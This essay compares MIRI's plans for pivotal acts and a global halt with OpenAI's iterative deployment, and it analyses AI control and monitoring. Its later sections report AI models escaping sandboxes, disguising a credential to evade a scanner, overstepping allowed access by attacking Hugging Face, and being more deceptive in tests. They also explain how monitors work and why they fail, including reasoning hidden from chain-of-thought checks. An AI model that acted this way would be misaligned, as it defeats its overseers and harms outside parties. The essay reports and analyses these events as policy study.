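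Several acts might suffice, and MIRI's staff advised developers to choose whichever was easiest to align. Yudkowsky reasoned that when people first build a dangerous AI, a slightly more powerful system is slightly more dangerous, so they should prefer the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking from it. An AI that searches for solutions within one branch of engineering will surprise its operators less than one that searches every field for any means to an end. The plan that needs the least dangerous thinking may not be the one that looks gentlest from outside. Persuading the world's governments to agree to a ban would damage no property, but an AI that could do it would have to be very good at influencing people, and that skill is especially undesirable in a system whose aims are in doubt.

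Yudkowsky does not set a high standard for alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he says he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting the chance that it kills everyone below near-certainty.

His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that developers use to train most AI. He does not recommend it, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over a complicated world, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He chose the example partly because he could disown it. Every pivotal act he knows of is far outside what politicians would consider, and this one takes slightly more power than is needed to stop other people from destroying the world a few months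 or years later. Readers pointed out that factories would make more chips. To keep the danger away, the machines would have to remain in place or somebody would have to watch the factories.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI preferred something closer to Arbital's example. An AGI would help build fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene in particular places before anything dangerous happened. The standard reply is that an AI good enough at neuroscience to help build such copies would already be dangerously capable.

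### Why a weak system would not do

*AGI Ruin* argues that no weak, obviously safe AI could end the danger. Time is limited because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. If one group has the capability to destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to have it two years later, and building a harmless AI does nothing to stop them. He writes that a sponge is harmless too, but it will not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

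Yudkowsky argues that the first group with AGI has to do something big enough to stop the rest. People can't do this unaided, because their rivals don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as they are. The group would need an AI that can work out how, and a system that powerful is not safe merely because it is limited. He concludes, "There are no pivotal weak acts," and compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in the right properties and its operators keep them in place.

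This matters for alignment because of what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. In his view, a misaligned system at a dangerous level of ability kills everyone, so nobody can train it by letting it fail and correcting it. Its good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, but some problems may not appear under safe conditions. For example, an AI will deceive its programmers about its aims only once it is clever enough to see the benefit. He reckons that if this problem appears at a typical point, about half of the others will first appear even later.

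The argument is strong against a team acting alone, but how much power such a team needs depends on how hard everyone else resists. With enough cooperation from governments, it might need no AI at all. Yudkowsky briefly allowed for this, writing that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he saw little prospect of that, because the leaders of some large laboratories openly disdained talk of AGI safety. Developers who plan to hand alignment research to AI are relying on his conclusion being wrong in another way, because they hope a fairly safe system can do the decisive work.

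### Critch's alternative

Andrew Critch, another researcher who works on extinction risk from AI, accepted much of this but thought the conclusion harmful. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them would probably cause it. But he disagreed that the first team should shut down the others by force, whether through hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such a shutdown.

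His first complaint was that such an intention harms the team that holds it. The team has to hire staff who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop trusting the team, and as it grows its members stop trusting one another. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Their rivals hear about the plan from departing employees, fear for their own property and safety, and race harder.

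He also thought the argument skipped a step. A company will probably build other surprising things on the way to AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute. Critch was happy for humanity to have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AGI companies to plan it.

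Two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguished an outcome from who brings it about. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would be far more secure and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch argued that trying for the process was safer and more practical, because the world would change piece by piece and nobody would have reason to panic about a single laboratory. He did not claim that humanity would manage the coordination.

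Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening. Another commenter doubted that the immune system would work, because anything complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for a rogue AI to hack.

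Bensinger objected that a "safer" action can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators blocked coronavirus tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, committees and extra steps could make a careful AGI project less likely to cause a catastrophe itself but let a careless project overtake it. He welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but did not want people to shun the idea of pivotal acts, in case humanity needed one.

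These replies show that a process can be as coercive as an act, but they do not refute Critch's point about intentions. If rivals race because they expect a laboratory to attack them, the plan does damage before anyone builds an AGI, even if the laboratory never acts. Katzke and Futerman make much the same argument about rival states. On the other hand, Critch's process depends on governments taking the danger seriously, and one reader replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan when nobody knows how to persuade the relevant institutions.

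### The complaint about heroic steps

In the discussion under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a critic objected to the very concept of a pivotal act, calling it a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is actually harder. Reducing the risk from AI involves a great many people and incentives. Brainstorming about tiny robots that destroy GPUs is more comfortable, but the robots may be the harder problem. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not set off the next, rather than relying on one strong intervention. The critic conceded that a commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but said that most of the safety in power stations comes from duller measures. As AI becomes more powerful, developers might also find that aligned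 systems perform better, and such incentives could put the world on a safer path without any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

MIRI's side replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads to a good future without some large, deliberate action. It argued that people can't tell from general rules about complex systems when a situation is an exception. On this view, concrete plans look harder than vague ones only because their difficulties are visible, whereas vagueness lets people avoid the trade-offs.

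The two sides differ over whether small improvements add up. The critic expects many modest changes to keep lowering the yearly risk in the survival formula. MIRI's staff think a single careless project is enough to kill everyone, so even if most companies improve, the risk stays high until something stops the last careless project. In a related exchange, Bensinger offered to discuss pivotal processes in public as serious options while giving them a 2–5% chance of being how the future is saved, if his opponents would do the same for pivotal acts. One of them had just given planned pivotal acts about the same odds, though neither side had a method for deriving these figures.

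The discussion also clarified how long the effects of a pivotal act must last. Some people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years. A participant replied that a six-year delay is enough only if somebody has a second plan that will succeed within six years. Otherwise, the participant said, the act must let people wait as long as they need to, because plans to do something very novel by a set date tend to fail. MIRI's proposed halt would later have to meet the same standard.

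### The change of 2023

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI began to scale back. A year later Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

MIRI's opinion of politics changed. Its staff had expected people outside the field to dismiss the danger, but in 2023 many didn't. Yudkowsky asked governments in TIME to shut down large training runs, and his article was the most read on the magazine's site that week. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Malo Bourgon, who was there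 and had recently become MIRI's chief executive, wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted this at the start of the year.

MIRI therefore made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main aim. Such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI asked that they at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws, procedures and control over computing power they would need to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. They could decide later whether to use it.

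Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, added a dissent to the published strategy, arguing that MIRI's real advantage over the medium and long term was research. She thought that technical work on safety standards, aimed at scientific advisers and decision makers in laboratories, would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. A reader questioned the strategy's pessimism about alignment, estimating that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea, and a field can look hopeless until somebody abandons a mistaken assumption. The argument has some force, but a field that may be one insight from success may also be many decades from that insight, and a worldwide halt is one way to allow time to find it.

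### What states would have to enforce

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, as quoted by MIRI (2025), is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says this is a stronger claim than that the risk is worryingly high. The claim is absolute, but it applies only under that condition, which leaves room for other techniques and a better understanding. MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence one day and would regard a future without it as a tragedy, so its halt would defer the exit from AI risk.

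MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty to accompany the book, then developed it into a report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. People could keep using existing AI, but members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the ceiling.

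States that do not trust each other need a way to check compliance, so the draft relies on tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that rate, 16 of them would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and take about five years to reach the training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster just under the limit could complete a run of 10²² operations in 18 days. To reach the ceiling much sooner than five years, a cheat would have to link many small clusters or hide a large one.

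Counting chips is not enough because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2022, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below a ceiling of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. This ban looks like the hardest part to enforce, since ideas are easier to hide than data centres and inspectors cannot easily tell what a researcher is working on.

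The draft has no fixed term, and the halt would last until AI could be developed without the dangers the halt is meant to prevent. The governance team thought the terms would be technically sufficient if states adopted them at once, but that advances in AI could undermine them. It also conceded that the political will did not exist. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act, so an agreement that states can leave is a weaker case by MIRI's older standard.

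### What would end the halt

The 2024 strategy sets two conditions for ending the halt. Humanity's knowledge of these systems, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, must change drastically, and people must be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. The strategy gives no test for either condition, and MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that regulators might have trouble telling when it was safe to go ahead.

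Soares suggested a way round this: researchers could stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on making humans smarter. They might enhance living brains or run detailed copies of brains on computers (whole-brain emulation). He and Yudkowsky both think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence and should leave it to smarter successors. Success is easier to recognise here than in alignment, because researchers can test whether a person has become better at solving problems. But the work could also lead to disaster. One of Arbital's examples of an existential catastrophe starts with a very detailed brain scan, which shows researchers how the cortex works and quickly leads to a misaligned AI based on the same principles.

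Other campaigners want a halt but would end it differently. *A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, proposes three phases in a fixed order. In the first, countries adopt laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they set up an international system of oversight that can survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control, including a way to measure intelligence and methods for building systems that are safe by design.

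In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. It says the ban should not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

| Proposal | Who acts | What stops | What ends the wait |
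|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 chain | One well-run AGI project | Every other project that could destroy the world | People reach sound conclusions about the long-run future |
| MIRI's strategy since 2023 | Major governments | Progress towards smarter-than-human AI | Drastically better understanding, and security against misuse |
| MIRI's 2025 draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Development can proceed without the dangers |
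| *A Narrow Path* | National governments, then international bodies | Superintelligence, for 20 years at first | A science of AI that humans can control |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not specified | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |

A fixed period is easier to explain to a legislature than an open-ended one, but it is also easier to wait out, and nobody knows whether 20 years is enough for the science. Only the *Statement* requires the public's consent, which guards against a group of experts deciding for everyone. Scientific consensus is hard to apply because scientists usually agree that something is safe after trying it, and if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, they would have to agree beforehand.

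The longer a halt must last, the better its enforcement must be. If a halt has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years and a 61% chance of lasting 50. A collapse would not be a catastrophe in itself, but it would restart the race with whatever chips and algorithms the world had by then. MIRI's favoured way out of the halt, raising a generation of enhanced humans, would take decades and so would require very reliable inspections.

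The conditions also leave open who should control a superintelligence once people can build one safely. The podcast Clearer Thinking discussed this question in an interview with Bourgon. In 2017, MIRI left the decision to the stable period, and the halt also postpones it.

### Staff, money and message

MIRI's actions fit its stated beliefs unusually well. In 2017 it planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and to raise its budget from $1.9 million to $2.8 million in 2018. By December 2025 it had two main teams, one for communications and one for governance, both working towards a halt. About seven people worked full-time on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Its projected 2026 budget of about $8 million included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.6 million for operations. The remaining $2.3 million was for research, but MIRI counts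 most of its governance work as research, so technical alignment gets only a small part of that money.

MIRI's total spending changed much less than what the money was for. It ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024, and was about $7.1 million in 2025. MIRI's leaders ended its alignment research because they thought it was failing. They began cutting it in late 2020, more than two years before MIRI turned to policy and tried calling for an international halt instead.

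A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wants a pause would stop funding the research the pause is meant to make time for. Somebody replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work, as it did in 2025. The better answer is probably that MIRI thinks the research is useless without more time and would rather spend its money on getting that time. Somebody still has to do the research during a pause, and MIRI has mostly left that to others.

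MIRI's secrecy about its research also follows from its beliefs. An employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, confirmed that it began keeping research private by default years ago, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. The employee said this was not why MIRI publishes no complete list of its outputs and budget.

The clearest effect has been on how MIRI communicates. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* states the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and stay within the range of respectable opinion. She declined because she expected legislators to weaken an ordinary bill into an ineffective compromise, and to pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative would kill their children. This makes sense for people who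 think that one project is enough to destroy the world, since a ban with a large loophole would then give little protection. An organisation that expected to manage the risk indefinitely would have good reason to accept the compromise and seek stronger laws later.

MIRI also decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It argued that the abilities that worry it most cannot be shown until it is too late. Its case therefore rests on argument, which irritates its critics. One replied that the chance of extinction this century was under 20%, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% without a global pause. The same critic complained that MIRI's theory yields no novel predictions about what should happen before extinction. A defender pointed out that one can predict the climate of 2100 without predicting the weather in two months' time. Another reader answered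 that anybody who can predict the climate of 2100 can also say something about 2040 and 2070. That seems right, and it is fair to ask for such predictions from people who want to close down an industry. Others worried that if alignment seems to go well for a few years, whether or not the progress is real, people may stop listening to MIRI about anything else.

The public has listened so far. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, although producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. Donors were slower to respond. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to *Announcing major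 new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026). With the $10 million MIRI expected to have in reserve at the end of 2025, the total is about $26 million, more than three years of spending at the 2026 rate.

MIRI has kept to its position through 2026. In June, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news and analysis channel and again described MIRI's work as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt. That autumn, the chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown of the industry after a series of incidents with rogue AI, and MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It also published a memo, updated on 13 October, that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China wants to cooperate on governing AI. The memo addresses the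 most common objection to a halt, that China would never join one. It is evidence that China is willing to talk, but the Soviet Union was also willing to talk in 1946, and those negotiations failed over inspection and enforcement, which MIRI's draft agreement also depends on.

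## OpenAI: releasing models step by step

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, prefers to work forward from the present, whereas MIRI's staff worked backward from the future they wanted. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* rejected "working backward from hypothetical end states" in favour of small steps, with testing at each one. In this approach, which the company calls iterative deployment, it releases successive models and learns from each how to make the next one safe.

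### The loop and what it takes for granted

OpenAI tests a model and releases it, sometimes only to a few users at first. Its staff watch what the model does and how people use it. They fix problems by retraining the model, adding safeguards or writing new tests, then release a stronger model and repeat the process. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI also argued that the gradual arrival of AGI gives people outside the company time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and bring in regulation while the stakes are fairly low.

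The loop depends on continuous progress, as Google DeepMind's approach does. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, when systems jumped from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. Developers who expect such a jump can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. By 2025 the company saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

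Releasing models step by step also works only if developers can recover from their errors. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Yudkowsky thinks developers will face such a situation whatever they do, and calls it the "first critical try".

This strategy requires lessons from one model to hold for the next. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Someone also has to notice the errors, which becomes harder as models get better at hiding what they do.

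Small steps don't lower the risk by themselves. Ten small advances in ability cover the same distance as one large one, and the benefit comes from what developers learn in between. Suppose each new model would be g times as risky as its predecessor if nobody learned anything, and that the lessons remove a share s of that risk. From one release to the next, the risk changes by a factor of

b = g(1 − s)

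and, as with Eubanks's falling yearly risk, the total stays finite if b stays below 1. For example, let the first model carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and let g be 2. If the lessons remove 60% of the risk each time, b is 0.8 and the total over all future models is about 0.5%. If they remove only 40%, b is 1.2. The twentieth model then carries a risk of 3.2%, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere among the first twenty is about 17%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI made a similar point in 2023 when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

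### From the Charter to *Our principles*

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding in the next two years.

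That promise assumes the race ends when someone builds AGI. It resembles MIRI's 2017 hope for one careful leading project, but it includes no pivotal act, because OpenAI did not say what the leading project should do about everyone else. The promise is also hard to apply if progress is continuous, since it is then hard to tell when a rival has come close to AGI. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether the rival deserved its help.

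In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as one way its structure kept its incentives sound. It also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, for instance because releases helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. It gave no measurement for detecting such a shift. It suggested that the most advanced projects might one day have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models, and that outsiders might need to review a system before its training began. OpenAI ruled out one ending, writing that society could not stop AGI development forever and should not want to.

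By 2025 OpenAI had explained in more detail how it might handle models too risky for ordinary release. It might test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release a technology that an AI had invented without releasing the AI itself. It said it would also use several layers of defence, as nuclear engineers do.

Later that year, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI described two schools of thought. One regards AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, and holds that people can adapt to it with the usual tools of public policy. The other expects superintelligence to require something more. Iterative deployment belongs to the first school. OpenAI applied that school's reasoning to AI about as capable as the systems of that time, which it wanted to spread with little extra regulation, but it did not claim that this reasoning would hold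 for superintelligence.

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) extended the loop from the company to all of society. He wrote that society has to contend with each new level of AI ability, understand it and integrate it. His examples of this work included defences against any new pathogen and the use of AI to secure open-source software. He called this an expansion of iterative deployment and acknowledged that it takes time.

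Society may take longer than a software team to go through the loop once. If a legislature needs two years to respond to a model and new models come out every few months, it will still be working on the first when the sixth is released. Altman did not say that OpenAI would wait, but he expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". The principles don't include the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

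### The argument over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious uses. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI used this decision to illustrate the outlook it had given up. It presented the decision as excessive caution towards a weak system, which had made sense only when the company expected a sudden jump.

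Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, wrote on X in March 2025 that he liked most of the statement but thought this passage rewrote history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from a small version in February 2019 to the full model that November, and had published what it learned along the way. Brundage argued that this was iterative deployment and did not rest on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

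Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He read the passage as implying that worries are alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the default is to keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't show that the caution was a mistake given what people knew in 2019, since a precaution against a 5% risk will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

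Brundage seems to be right about the history, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since come close to agreeing. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that nervousness about GPT-2 had led the company to discover iterative deployment. But he still called the nervousness a "misplaced worry" in retrospect, which is the kind of hindsight Brundage had criticised.

The charge about the burden of proof fits the GPT-2 passage better than the rest of the 2025 statement. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, even if it is not yet causing harm. Altman's principles likewise favour caution under uncertainty and looser constraints as evidence comes in, which puts the burden on those who want to relax a safeguard. OpenAI's documents therefore contain both rules, and readers can tell which one it follows only from its decisions.

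### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and correction fails if even one error is irreversible. The 2025 statement includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms from AI, but it gives no rule for recognising beforehand which release might cause such a loss. MIRI's staff would regard the lack of such a rule as the whole problem.

Some errors can't be undone even though they aren't catastrophic. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can keep copies forever. OpenAI therefore wanted developers to consider, before sharing weights, how a malicious person might modify the model.

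OpenAI's other answer is to make each trial smaller, with fewer users and tighter controls. This reduces the damage from an error, but the company also learns less, because a restricted trial covers few of the situations that will arise in wider use. The approach also depends on the controls working. If a system has four layers of defence that each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if an AI can learn where all four layers are weak, together they may be little better than a single layer.

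### A model that would not stop at the sandbox

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Staff had been using the model under monitoring, and it had done things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests.

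In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training schedule. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then submitted its work. Earlier models had stopped trying when they reached such a barrier.

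In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that looked at each action separately could easily have approved every step.

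OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When they replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account, and reported no serious circumvention since.

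The company presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, with some justification. Staff found the problem while few people had access, and they could not have written the new tests without it. But quickly closing the GitHub submission did not undo the escape's effects, because other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the submission, including one from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The leaked idea was a harmless training trick, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to take back a more dangerous one.

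### Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation again during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents (models working on their own) that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

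The damage was recoverable, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and when a company learns from its failures, those failures can harm other people. The incident also raises doubts about whether lessons carry over, even within one company. Staff had already learned from the long-horizon model that an agent might break out of a sandbox to complete an assigned task. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

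OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times that year.

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model | The model got around its sandbox and a scanner | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Staff cleared the runs one workload at a time |
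| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The incident, and the hacking ability of the new model Astra | Training resumed with tighter security and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same concerns | Still on hold on 18 August, pending more evidence of alignment |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, in September | An agent left a training sandbox | Safety and security reviews |
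| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Developers now teach models to carry out long projects through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. During this training, a model often needs to run programs, which gives it opportunities to cause trouble before release.

Tests revealed Astra's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability and would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which OpenAI had never given a model before. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit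 them, without a person guiding each step.

Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not previously paused any AI development over safety. This is fairly good evidence that a written rule affected what the company did, even though the Future of Life Institute had just listed OpenAI among the developers that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Its own account of the pauses, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says that the incident and Astra's abilities had made the work more urgent, and that OpenAI halted research runs immediately after the incident.

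OpenAI paused only part of its work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research workloads remained paused on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher had peaked in mid-August, around the time of the pauses. Many of these experiments may have been small, since OpenAI was checking its safeguards with smaller training runs while its largest run was on hold. Still, the figure suggests that the pauses affected the kind of work researchers did more than the amount.

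Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Tests caught this problem before any customer had the model, as they had caught Astra's hacking ability. But the long-horizon model, the Hugging Face attack and the September escape all surprised the company while its models were running.

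### The cost of watching

The long-horizon model, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agent that left its sandbox in September were all running inside OpenAI at the time and had not yet been released to the public. In the original loop, release was the risky step, and staff made corrections in the laboratory. OpenAI now has to guard against its models during training and testing, so it has extended the loop to cover those stages.

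The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The two limits add up to about an hour, which is how long the earlier model took to find a hole in its sandbox.

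OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the company runs ten times as many agents, it will need ten times as much monitoring, unless it finds a more efficient method. It did not describe any point at which the monitoring could stop. It also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so some of the safeguards will themselves be models that somebody has to check.

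On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company regards full safety cases like those used in aviation as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards among research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training now takes place without an internet connection and that research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is much faster than the August alert times, but it doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the instruction.

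### A transition, or limits that keep rising

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that if progress continues on its present path, he expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors (Pachocki, 2026). He believes no developer, including OpenAI, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

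His concern about monitoring affects the loop because staff can correct only what they notice. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more of it without writing it down.

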